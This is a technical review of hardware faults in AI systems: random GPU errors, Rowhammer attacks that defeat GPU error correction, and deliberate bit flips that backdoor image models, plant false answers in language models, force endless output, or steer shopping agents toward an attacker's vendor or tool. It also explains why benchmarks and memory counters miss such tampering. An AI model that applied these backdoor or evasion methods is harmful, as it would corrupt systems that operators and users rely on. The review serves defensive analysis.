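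In longer answers, a few tokens matter much more than the rest. Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at each of several points in the solution to one maths problem. At most points the answer was still right almost every time, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect these were tokens the solution depended on, such as a number used later in the calculation.

Yet reasoning step by step makes a model more robust to these errors. Sun and colleagues gave two models the same maths problems twice, once with the usual written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the final number. With reasoning, calculation errors barely affected the results, because the models often noticed or worked around a wrong token before they reached the answer. That comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning, since the researchers injected calculation errors only into the reasoning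 and never into the final answer. Reasoning also helped with memory errors, which are a fairer test because they lasted from start to finish. But every answer got exactly one error, whatever its length. On a real faulty GPU, a long chain of reasoning takes more calculations and would probably run into more errors.

The number format matters at least as much. Sun and colleagues confirmed that models are more fragile in bfloat16 than in float16. They also found that versions of Qwen2.5-7B compressed to four-bit or eight-bit weights kept nearly all their accuracy after memory errors. Many operators already compress models to save memory, which also gives them this protection.

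Compressing a model only to protect it from errors is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in Phi-3.5-mini to eight-bit arithmetic. On a set of science questions, this raised accuracy after an error from 81.8% to 83.0%, but lowered accuracy without errors from 85.2% to 84.4%. On these figures, the change would raise overall accuracy only if errors struck more than roughly four answers in ten.

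The evidence on model type is mixed. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain several alternative sub-networks and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. An error in an expert that the router doesn't pick has no effect. Huang and colleagues found that a Microsoft model of this type withstood memory errors better than its ordinary counterpart on multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, and found that the mixture did better only when writing longer text. Each comparison used only one pair of models, and the mixture that Sun and colleagues tested came from a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so the disagreement may reflect the particular models more than the design.

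Both studies found that the router itself is sensitive to errors. When Sun and colleagues put memory errors into it during translation, 78.6% of the errors changed the choice of experts, and nearly half of those changed at least one word or word-piece of the output. Translation quality fell by only about 2%, so most of the changes must have been minor.

It is unclear whether larger models are safer. Chai and colleagues found that the larger version within each model family masked more errors, while Sun and colleagues saw no clear pattern in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Both findings could be right, because Chai and colleagues tested smaller models, up to 3.2 billion weights, and the errors in their tests could also affect memory addresses and crash the program. Neither study tested models close in size to the largest commercial ones.

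All three inference studies used random errors in healthy GPUs. A defective GPU can make the same kind of error repeatedly, which may do more harm than one random bit flip. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more harm.

### Tracing a wrong answer

An operator who receives complaints about bad answers has to work out whether the chips, the software or the model caused them. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem shows how hard that can be. In August and early September, three overlapping problems made some answers from its Claude models worse. Some users who wrote in English got replies with stray Thai or Chinese characters.

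The three problems came from software and configuration, not faulty chips. Anthropic had sent some requests to servers configured for a different kind of request, misconfigured some of its TPU servers, and run into a bug in the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs. The company needed weeks to sort this out because the problems affected different models and types of hardware at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's own tests did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The compiler bug also came and went depending on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on.

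Engineers could easily have taken that last symptom for a hardware fault, because the faulty servers that Ma and colleagues tested also seemed to make fewer errors when closely monitored. Even the stray characters would not have shown whether the hardware was at fault, because a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese when Huang and colleagues injected bit flips into it.

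## Rowhammer in GPU memory and the limits of error correction

Rowhammer lets an attacker flip bits in a GPU's memory on purpose, using only an ordinary program, whereas the errors described so far were accidents or researchers' imitations of them. Until August 2026, error-correcting memory (ECC) was enough to stop the published Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which holds each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip opens a whole row whenever a program needs data from it. Because the charges leak away, the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Opening a row drains a little extra charge from the rows next to it. If a program makes the chip open one row often enough between two refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose enough charge to flip their bits. The program never accesses the data it changes, so the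 rules that keep one program out of another's memory don't prevent this.

DRAM has become more sensitive to Rowhammer as manufacturers have packed the cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites tests in which the first bits flipped after about 139,000 openings of a row in older DDR3 memory, but after only 4,800 in LPDDR4, a newer low-power type. Manufacturers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Researchers have found ways around these circuits, first in computers' main memory and since 2025 in GPUs.

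### How SECDED works

Workstation GPUs use a code called SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection". The memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The groups overlap so that every position belongs to a different combination of groups. When the GPU reads the block, it repeats the counts. If one bit has flipped, the combination of failed checks identifies its position, and the hardware flips it back. One more check covers the whole block. It fails after one flip but passes after two, because two flips don't change whether the total number of 1s is odd or even.

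A textbook version protects four data bits with four check bits. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the group checks, position 8 holds the overall check, and the other positions hold the data. If a single bit flips, the positions of the failed group checks add up to its position. For the data 1011, the stored word is 01100110.

| Flipped positions | Word as read | Failed group checks | Overall check | Result |
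|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Passes | The hardware returns 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Fails | It repairs position 6 and returns 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Passes | It reports an error that it can't repair |
| 3, 6 and 7 | 01000000 | 2 | Fails | It "repairs" position 2 and returns 0000 |

Three flips make the same checks fail as a single flip in position 2 would. The hardware therefore changes a bit that was correct and returns wrong data without reporting an error. In larger blocks, the failed checks from three flips sometimes point to a position that doesn't exist, and the hardware then reports an error.

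Real memory uses larger blocks because they need proportionally fewer check bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) describes two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data on NVIDIA's workstation cards with GDDR6. GDDR6 is common on gaming and workstation cards, while NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPUs use stacked memory called HBM. On a GDDR6 card, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the 48 GB on an RTX A6000 workstation card, and can slow programs by up to 10%.

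Some operators avoid this overhead by leaving ECC off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out GDDR6 workstation cards with ECC off by default.

### From a ruined model to control of the host

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card. They tested about 1% of the memory of an RTX A6000 with error correction (ECC) turned off and produced eight flips.

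Even one bit flip could ruin a model. In tests on five image-recognition models, flipping the top exponent bit of a single float16 weight lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. In one case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would score about the same. An operator would probably notice such a collapse quickly. More selective changes require flipping particular bits, and researchers have studied those attacks mostly in simulation.

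In spring 2026, three papers showed that Rowhammer on a GPU can go beyond damaging a model and give an ordinary program control of the host, the computer that contains the GPU. In each attack, the program first gained access to all of the GPU's memory. All three attacks worked with ECC off.

GPUBreach had the most direct consequences for AI. On an A6000, Lin and colleagues read secret encryption keys and a language model's weights from the GPU's memory. They also reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to 0% by altering the code of a maths library the models used. This left the weights intact, so a checksum of them would not have detected the change.

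GDDRHammer tested 25 GPUs from two generations and found that nearly all the A6000s, which are from the Ampere generation, were vulnerable (Hu and colleagues). The A6000 in the 2025 experiment was therefore not unusually vulnerable. On one of the A6000s, an ordinary program could read and change everything in the host's memory. The security expert Bruce Schneier reports that the third attack, GeForge, produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a gaming card, and 202 on an A6000 (Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*).

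The three attacks differed in whether they could get past the host's IOMMU, a unit that limits which host memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Wan's *GeForge* lists access to host memory only for machines without an active IOMMU, and GDDRHammer had the same limit. Schneier quotes an article that describes the IOMMU as off by default. GPUBreach gained full administrator control even with the IOMMU on. A GPU has to share some memory with its driver, the software that controls it from the host, and an IOMMU can't block that memory without stopping the GPU from working.

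### Why ECC failed against GPUThor

SECDED fails when several flips land in the same block, and the risk rises steeply with the number of flips. A rough estimate treats the flips as landing at random. If there are n flips and N blocks, then

blocks with two flips ≈ n² ÷ (2N)

blocks with three flips ≈ n³ ÷ (6N²)

GPUHammer produced eight flips in half a gigabyte of memory, which contains about 34 million blocks of 16 bytes. The chance that any two flips would share a block was about one in a million, and ECC could repair all eight. With ten times as many flips, there should be about 100 times as many blocks with two flips and 1,000 times as many with three.

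GPUThor produces far more bit flips than GPUHammer. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Ampere workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, the increase over GPUHammer was about 7,000 times. Their larger figure, up to 23,500 times, compares the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four, with GPUHammer's A6000.

The results fit the rough estimate fairly well. The A5000 had about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, or some 17 million blocks. For that many flips, the formulas predict about 266 blocks with two flips and an even chance of one with three. The card had 306 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. The other three cards together had 81 blocks with two flips and none with three. ECC had stopped the earlier attacks because they produced few flips, but it no longer protected the memory once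 an attack produced many more.

The researchers could turn ECC on only for their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a provider that didn't offer the option. With ECC on, GPUThor caused a detected uncorrectable error about once an hour. (The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives a rate of one every two hours.) Each error stops every program on the card, which then needs a reset. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. Lin and colleagues estimate that an A5000 would fail every 20 minutes under attack, so it could spend about half its time recovering.

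Repeated attacks can also make a card unusable for longer. After each detected error, the GPU retires the affected row and replaces it with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank, a section of the memory, the GPU counts as defective and qualifies for return to the manufacturer. An attacker who caused one error an hour in the same bank could reach that point in about nine hours.

GPUThor also took control of the host on the A6000 with ECC on, but only with the IOMMU off. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* attributes the result to all four cards. They did not separately show that they could alter a model there, but anyone with full control of the host can replace the model's weights.

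Triple flips made the takeover possible because ECC passed on wrong data as if it were correct. Even detected errors could help the attacker, because a program could use the damaged data before the GPU stopped. The usual assumption that a detected error is safe therefore holds only if the hardware stops before any program uses the wrong data.

### Which systems are exposed

All five attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, but ordinary user rights are enough. Someone who only types questions into a chatbot doesn't have this access, but another customer on a shared GPU may. A company that never shares its GPUs may still be exposed if it unknowingly runs malicious code. The Next Web gives the examples of a downloaded model, a software package that a training script installs, and an AI agent that can run programs on the card.

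The type of card also matters. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Hu and colleagues tried several variations of their attack on the Ada generation, which followed Ampere, and found none. These results are good evidence that the published attacks don't work unchanged on those cards.

The tests that found no bit flips are weak evidence that those cards are safe. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of them. The only model with HBM they tested was the A30, not the A100 or H100, which run many of the large AI models. The A10 and the mobile RTX 3080 also showed no flips, even though both are Ampere cards with GDDR6, so generation and memory type alone don't determine whether a card is vulnerable. Some memory chips may have built-in defences that stopped the attack, but a new attack might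 get around them.

HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 openings of a row. Those tests required special equipment, and a program on a GPU may not be able to open rows fast enough or avoid the chip's defences. The same doubt applies to GPUThor's warning about the A100. That GPU still relies on SECDED, so three flips in one block could pass unnoticed, but the paper does not show that an attacker can cause those flips on it.

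Newer memory types, such as HBM3 and GDDR7, have error correction inside each memory chip. It is on automatically and can repair single bit flips before they reach the rest of the GPU. But it also hides early signs of an attack, and researchers have already bypassed similar protection in DDR5, the main memory of recent computers. The GPUHammer website lists the H100 and the RTX 5090 as currently unaffected, which seems fair but is not a guarantee.

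### NVIDIA's advice in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by recommending ECC. Its notice, as The Hacker News quotes it, cited the researchers' finding that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists products from Volta to Blackwell among those the advice covered. The advice was sound against the attack known at the time, because that attack produced only single-bit flips, which ECC can correct.

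After GPUThor, NVIDIA broadened its advice in a notice that The Next Web dates to 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers, summarises the notice for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It also tells operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they share GPUs. OSG warns that ECC alone is not a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

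ECC is still worth turning on. It corrects single bit flips, which stops the simpler attacks, and it turns most double flips into crashes instead of wrong answers, although an attacker can use those crashes to interrupt the service. The IOMMU adds protection for the host, and none of the five papers demonstrated a host takeover with both defences on. But the IOMMU does not protect the GPU's own memory, where the weights are, so it helps less against wrong answers from a model than against losing control of the server.

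The recommendation to use data-centre GPUs has a less certain basis. These GPUs handle memory errors better, and nobody has shown a Rowhammer attack on an A100 or H100. But so few researchers have tested them that an operator can't tell how much of their apparent safety comes from better memory and how much from a lack of attempts.

The Toronto researchers also advise against sharing one GPU between customers who don't trust each other. Giving them separate GPUs removes the easiest route to another customer's model, however good or bad the ECC is. It costs money, because a provider can no longer fill one card with small jobs from different customers. It also doesn't protect against malicious code inside a customer's own software, so operators still need to restrict what runs on the card. That has become more urgent since GPUThor was published. According to The Next Web, the researchers planned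 to release their attack code on 15 November 2026.

### What error counters can miss

The GPU counts the errors it corrects, so an attack that produces thousands of flips should be easy to detect. An administrator can set an alarm for a sudden rise in the count. Tests on the A5000 with ECC off produced about 300 flips for every double flip and 47,000 for every triple flip. An attacker who hammers memory at random would probably set off the alarm long before causing a silent error.

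Lin and colleagues point out two gaps in this defence. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops rising, so an administrator who checks only the total may miss a continuing attack. The GPU's records of retired rows omit silent errors, because the GPU retires a row only after it detects an error it can't repair.

The counters are therefore most useful if software reads them often and reacts to the first unusual rise. The operator can then stop the suspicious program and reload the model's weights from a trusted copy. Counters that have stopped rising don't show that the memory is healthy. An alarm also doesn't reveal which earlier answers were wrong, and a worn memory chip can cause the same alarm as an attack.

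### Stronger codes and better memory

A stronger code could repair more flips per block. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, a code used in servers since the 1990s that can correct all the errors from one failed memory chip. It would make Rowhammer harder to exploit, but it needs more storage and memory bandwidth. SECDED already takes 6.25% of the memory on a GDDR6 card, and large models often need all the available memory. Any code can handle only a limited number of flips, so more intense attacks could eventually defeat a stronger one too.

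Another option is only to detect changes in the data. Researchers have proposed memory that stores a short cryptographic code with the data and checks the data against it at each read. The code can reveal many flips at once, but it can't restore the correct value by itself. Detection is often enough for a chatbot, because the server can reload the weights from storage.

The most thorough approach is to prevent the bit flips. With per-row activation counting, the memory chip counts how often it opens each row. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the GPU's memory controller, which pauses normal traffic so that the chip can refresh the neighbouring rows. This works even if the attacker finds a new way to spread the accesses, as long as the limit is low enough and the chip counts every opening.

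Existing GDDR6 cards can't get this protection through a software update. The GPUHammer website describes it as a redesign of the memory, and Lin and colleagues note that researchers have not yet measured the overhead of many such defences on GPUs. A simpler feature, refresh management, is already part of the GDDR6 standard. It counts activity for each bank and gives the chip extra time to refresh when the bank is busy. Some GDDR6X chips use it, which may help explain why GPUThor produced no bit flips on the card with that memory. But including the feature in a standard doesn't guarantee that hardware will use it, and Hu and colleagues cite studies that found CPUs with DDR5 memory did not.

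Hu and colleagues also suggest physically separating different programs' data from each other and from the data that controls access to memory. Driver changes could provide some of this separation on existing cards. Separation is difficult because rows with consecutive addresses aren't necessarily next to each other inside the chip.

Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also limit the damage from a detected error. Error containment stops only the affected program instead of every program on the card, and the GPU can take the damaged part of memory out of use without a full reset. This makes it much harder for one customer to crash everyone else's work. Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures, which slows an attack further. But all these features depend on the GPU detecting the error, so a triple bit flip that ECC miscorrects to a wrong value doesn't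 trigger any of them.

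## What deliberately flipped bits can do to a model

Random errors usually do a language model little harm, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip can do much more. In some published tests, flipping a single bit reduced a language model's score to zero.

Deliberately chosen bit flips do more harm than random ones because some weights affect the model's output far more than others. Changing a typical weight disturbs one small calculation, and the effect soon fades. But a few weights feed into numbers that much of the rest of the model uses, so an error in one of them reaches many later calculations.

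A random flip will almost never hit such a weight. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) found 40 bits in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B that could each push the model's test score below the level of guessing if flipped alone. The model has about 237 billion bits, so a random flip has about a one in six billion chance of hitting one of those 40. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers tested only 100 candidates. But even if there were a million times as many, a random flip would miss them more than 99.9% of the time.

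*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares chosen and random bit flips in Qwen and DeepSeek models. Accuracy averaged 5.2% after one group of chosen flips and 57.3% after random ones. The paper also describes a remote attack that flips a chosen bit every time. This looks doubtful because the reported rate of memory accesses seems far too low for Rowhammer, and the attacker must already be able to run a program on the victim's computer.

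### From 84 flips to one

Researchers began with image-recognition models. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan published an attack that ruined such models by flipping a small number of bits, and Hong and colleagues studied the damage a single flip can do. According to Yan and colleagues, attacks of this kind cut the accuracy of ResNet, a widely used image model, to 0.1% on the ImageNet photo collection, about the same as guessing.

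Rakin, He and Fan then used bit flips to plant a backdoor in a model that was already in use (*TBT*, 2019). A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For a small image model this took 84 flips, according to Roy, Wang and colleagues in *ROBBIN* (2026), and a method from 2021 needed 12. By 2025, researchers had reduced the number to one. They wanted fewer flips because flipping many particular bits at once is "highly challenging in practice", according to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*.

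### General collapse

*SBFA* shows that one flipped bit can reduce a language model's score on a multiple-choice exam to zero. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. In bfloat16, one flip took Qwen2.5-7B from 71% to 0%, Llama-3.1-8B from 68% to 0% and Qwen3-14B from 77% to 0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving valid options. The damage carried over to other tasks. A flip chosen for its effect on MMLU took Qwen3-8B from 62% to 0% on school maths problems and from 83% to 41% on easy science questions.

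Compressing the weights to eight-bit integers helped a little. When the researchers flipped bits only in the compressed weights, one flip still pushed the score below random guessing in 11 of 14 tests. All these figures come from the most damaging of three attempts, scored on 100 questions, so they show what an attack can achieve, not its typical effect.

A newer study found that most single flips do much less, even when a published method has picked them. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped the 64 bits ranked highest by each of five such methods, one at a time, for a total of 320 flips in each of three models with eight-bit weights. Accuracy on MMLU fell by half or more after 120 of the flips in Mistral-7B, but after only two in Llama-2-7B and three in Gemma-2-2B. Across all three models, 78% of the flips lowered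 accuracy by less than a tenth, if at all.

The two studies are compatible. *SBFA* reports the worst flip its search could find, while Wang and colleagues count every flip, and most of the methods they used were designed to flip several bits together. A single flip can ruin a language model, but few do, and some models are much more fragile than others.

### Wrong answers to chosen questions

An operator will soon notice a model that scores zero. The same three researchers therefore looked for flips that change a model's answers to particular questions without changing its other answers. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) used two questions: who was the first president of the United States, and which mountain is the highest? After three or four flips, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador. A 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model needed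 seven flips, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 13 or 14.

The damaged Qwen3-8B still solved 81% to 85% of the school maths problems. It is hard to say how much accuracy it had lost, because *TFL* gives no scores for the undamaged models. The 62% in *SBFA* is lower than the damaged model's score, so the two tests must have differed, and that figure can't serve as a baseline.

A plausible falsehood took fewer bit flips than an absurd one. Getting Qwen3-8B to name Harrison took one flip, and getting it to name "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took eight. When both answers were absurd, the attack needed 32 flips, and the model's maths score dropped to 60%. Users are therefore least likely to notice the false answers that are easiest to plant.

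Researchers have also shown that bit flips can weaken a model's safety training.

### Backdoors in image models

The best-known single-flip backdoor comes from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which tested four types of image model on four sets of pictures. With one bit flipped, the models gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 99.6% of pictures that contained the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 0.06%.

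Roy and colleagues repeated this attack on three real DDR4 desktop memory modules, and it worked much less well. Hammering a row flips every weak cell nearby, so the attack also changed bits in the model that the attacker had not planned to change. On the module with the fewest weak cells, the attack still worked well against a small model. On the other two, that model's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 90% to 78% and 64%. A larger model's accuracy fell from 93% to between 53% and 75%, depending on the module. An operator who tested the model would notice drops of that size.

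Roy and colleagues' own attack, *ROBBIN*, takes the unplanned flips into account. On all three modules, it succeeded on about 90% of pictures with the trigger and kept ordinary accuracy above 83%. But it made between 70 and 434 flips in the eight-bit models, instead of just one. It also lowered the small model's ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points, far more than the 0.06% in the study by Li and colleagues.

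The flips also account for only part of the 90%. With undamaged weights, the trigger alone fooled the small model in 49% or 62% of cases, depending on the number format, so roughly half or more of the attack's success on that model came from the altered picture.

### Answers that never end

A language model finishes an answer by producing a special end token. If flipped bits make this token very unlikely, the model keeps writing until it reaches the server's length limit. Customers who pay by the token then pay more, and the operator's GPUs have less capacity for other users. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) produced this effect by flipping one to four bits in each of the ten language models they tested, which had 1.5 to 16 billion weights.

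Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied deliberate bit flips in mixture-of-experts models. After 111 flips, Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, gave answers about 26 times as long as normal when asked to sort news stories by topic. It still sorted 80% of them correctly, compared with 84% before. DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost much more accuracy, falling from 81% to 16% on the same task and from 92% to zero on judging whether film reviews were positive.

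"Infinite" generation in this study means reaching a limit of 1,024 tokens. Most commercial services also set a limit, which caps the cost of each request but leaves the damaged weights in place.

### Agents that take the wrong action

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can use outside tools, such as a shop's search page. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes flipping up to 50 bits in online shopping agents built on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. When the user's request contained a certain ordinary word, the altered agents chose the attacker's preferred vendor in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases. Without that word, they gave the same final output as the undamaged agent 90% to 100% of the time.

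The attack was less reliable when the word appeared in the middle of a task, for instance in a list of search results. Its success rate then ranged from 22% to 94%. The researchers attributed this to the longer text at that stage, which reduces the model's attention to any single word.

In another test, the flips changed which tool the agents used. When the trigger was present, the agents called the attacker's preferred service in 67% to 100% of cases, while at least 90% of final outputs stayed the same. A user who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect that the agent might have sent the query to a different company.

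*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* also includes an experiment in which the researchers switched off parts of a coding agent's model by hand, without flipping any bits. The agent's plans grew to nearly seven times their normal total length. The same might happen in an attack if bit flips could have the same effect as switching off those parts.

### Simulated flips and real memory

Most of these results come from software simulations, in which researchers change a bit in a copy of the model, run it and measure what happens. This is a sound way to study the model, but it assumes that the attacker can flip exactly that bit and no other.

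| Study | Effect | Flips | Made in real memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SBFA* | General collapse | Usually 1 | No |
| Wang, Larson and colleagues | From almost nothing to collapse | 1 | No |
| *TFL* | False answers to two questions | 3 to 14 | Partly: Rowhammer on a desktop computer, with no success rate given |
| Li and colleagues | Backdoor in image models | 1 | Yes, in the retest by Roy and colleagues, with much weaker results |
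| Roy and colleagues | Backdoor in image models | 70 to 434 in eight-bit models | Yes, on three DDR4 modules |
| *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* | Very long answers | 111 in the Mixtral test | No |
| *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* | Wrong purchases and tools | Up to 50 | No |

*ROBBIN* is the most realistic of these studies, though its attack required a lot of preparation. The attacker had to run a program on the same computer as the model, know the model's weights and influence where the computer placed the model in memory. The attacker also had to map the weak cells of that particular memory module in advance, because weak cells differ even between memory chips of the same type. The targets were image models in a desktop's main memory, whereas operators usually keep large language models in GPU memory.

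There is little hardware evidence on bit-flip attacks against language models. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues ran Rowhammer on a desktop with DDR3 memory and found about 5.5 million bits that could flip, fewer than one in 12,000. They don't report how often they managed to flip the bits the attack needed.

GPUHammer and GPUThor flipped bits in GPU memory, but flipping a particular bit is harder than flipping many. With ECC off, GPUThor flipped at most about one bit in 23,000. If an attacker knows 40 bits that would each ruin a model, and the weights are placed in memory at random, the chance that any of the 40 sits in a cell that can flip is below 0.2%, even on the most vulnerable card. Many cells also flip in only one direction, which lowers the attacker's chances further. The attackers in the hardware studies avoided this problem by influencing where the data was stored, so the estimate applies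 only to an attacker who can't do that.

ECC makes a precise attack even harder. None of the simulations included it, and neither *TFL* nor *ROBBIN* describes a hardware test with ECC on. SECDED should stop the single-flip attacks, which look the most alarming in theory. An attacker normally needs three flips in one block to get past SECDED unnoticed. That was rare even with GPUThor, and the block would also have to contain the right weight.

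All the attacks also require knowing the weights. Anyone can download an open model, so this requirement protects only companies that keep their weights secret. It may not protect a company that adapts an open model and keeps the result private. Wang, Larson and colleagues chose 64 bits by studying Llama-2-7B, then flipped the same bits in three models built on it that also process images. All 64 flips at least halved those models' accuracy, although only one had done so in Llama-2-7B.

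These studies therefore do not demonstrate a precise attack on a language model in GPU memory with ECC on. With ECC off, on a shared card of a vulnerable type, such an attack is plausible enough that an operator should plan for it. Simply breaking a model is much easier, because the attacker has many more bits to choose from.

### Good scores from damaged weights

Operators often check a model by running a benchmark and comparing the score with an earlier one. This will catch a collapse in performance but is poor at finding a backdoor. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on 1,000 random questions will typically vary by a bit more than one percentage point by chance. The 0.06% loss that Li and colleagues measured would be too small to distinguish from that variation. A bigger benchmark wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because ordinary questions don't contain the trigger.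 Likewise, a general test would reveal the false answers in *TFL* only if it happened to include a question about the first president or the highest mountain.

A model's behaviour can change visibly while its score barely changes. One method that Wang, Larson and colleagues tested on Llama-2-7B produced at least 14 flips, out of 64, after which the model gave the same answer to more than half of the MMLU questions, usually "A". Its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. An undamaged Llama-2-7B gets only 47% of these questions right, so answering "A" too often lowers its score less than one might expect. Counting how often each answer appears takes little compute and would have revealed the problem.

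Rowhammer changes the copy of the model in memory but not the file on disk, so inspecting the file won't reveal the damage. An auditor who loads the model afresh gets a clean copy, as Roy and colleagues point out, while the server may still be answering users from the damaged one. Reloading the model on the server removes the flips but also destroys the evidence, so an operator who suspects an attack should save a copy of the memory first.

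Only a few weights are highly sensitive, but tests so far suggest that protecting just those would not be enough. In *SBFA*, Guo and colleagues excluded the most vulnerable part of Llama-3.1-8B from their search and still found 18 other bits that could each ruin the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues blocked the 100 bits that their attack on agents relied on most, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time using other bits.

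Roy and colleagues had more success with a defence in which the operator tests the memory for cells that flip and never stores weights in the affected pages, which are small fixed-size sections of memory. On one module, this returned the small model's accuracy to its normal 91% and left the attacker with only the effect of the trigger itself. The affected pages made up 7% of the memory on the best of the three modules and 61% on the worst, where an operator would have to give up most of the memory or avoid only the weakest pages. The defence also relies on the operator finding every weak cell before an attacker does, so it works best alongside a direct check of the weights in memory, which doesn't depend on knowing where flips are likely.

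## Faults caused by physical access to the device

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the device, but an attacker with physical access may only need to disturb the chip's power supply or clock for a moment to make it compute wrongly. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) reports that hackers have broken into several games consoles this way. The published experiments on AI models used small devices and research boards, so they are weak evidence about the GPUs in data centres.

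### How a disturbance becomes a wrong number

A chip works in steps set by a clock signal. Between two ticks, electrical signals pass through a chain of logic gates, and at the next tick a small storage cell called a register stores the result. The result is reliable only if it arrives in time:

time through the gates + time the register needs ≤ time between ticks

Suppose the clock ticks once a nanosecond and a result normally needs 0.9 nanoseconds. If the voltage drops and the gates take 20% longer, the result needs 1.08 nanoseconds, and the register may store a wrong value. A tick that comes too early has the same effect. Heat can also cause these errors because it changes the gates' speed.

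An electromagnetic pulse induces currents in the chip's wiring, which can briefly lower the voltage in one area or flip stored bits. Laser light can flip bits at a precise spot, but this takes expensive equipment and usually requires opening the chip's package.

### Who could cause such a fault

The person holding the device has the best opportunity to cause a fault. A robot's owner might want to get around the restrictions on its model, and can try again after every crash. A technician has less time but has a legitimate reason to open the machine. *AFarePart* (2025) also lists insiders and malicious vendors as possible attackers in its study of AI on edge devices, which run a model where people use it rather than in a data centre.

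In some shared systems, another user could cause a fault without physical access to the device. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure. If several customers share one, their circuits share a power supply, so one customer's circuit can disturb another's, as *MaliGNNoma* (2024) describes. Lee and colleagues cite two experiments in which this produced wrong results in AI models. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud customers don't currently face this threat because Amazon gives each FPGA to one customer at a time.

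Attackers can also cause faults through software. Many processors let programs change the voltage and clock speed to save energy, and He and colleagues cite attacks that misused these controls on CPUs and GPUs.

### Experiments on small devices

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) lists 17 earlier experiments with physical faults in AI models. Twelve used microcontrollers (the simple chips found in appliances and sensors), four used FPGA boards, and one used a commercial AI accelerator, the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) studies this USB stick in more detail. The newest experiments, in *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov et al., 2026), used NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and other machines.

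| Device | Effect on the model | Access needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Mostly wrong labels for pictures | Physical | Hommes and colleagues |
| FPGA board | Much lower accuracy after faults in 0.1% of clock cycles | Control of the clock | Lee and colleagues |
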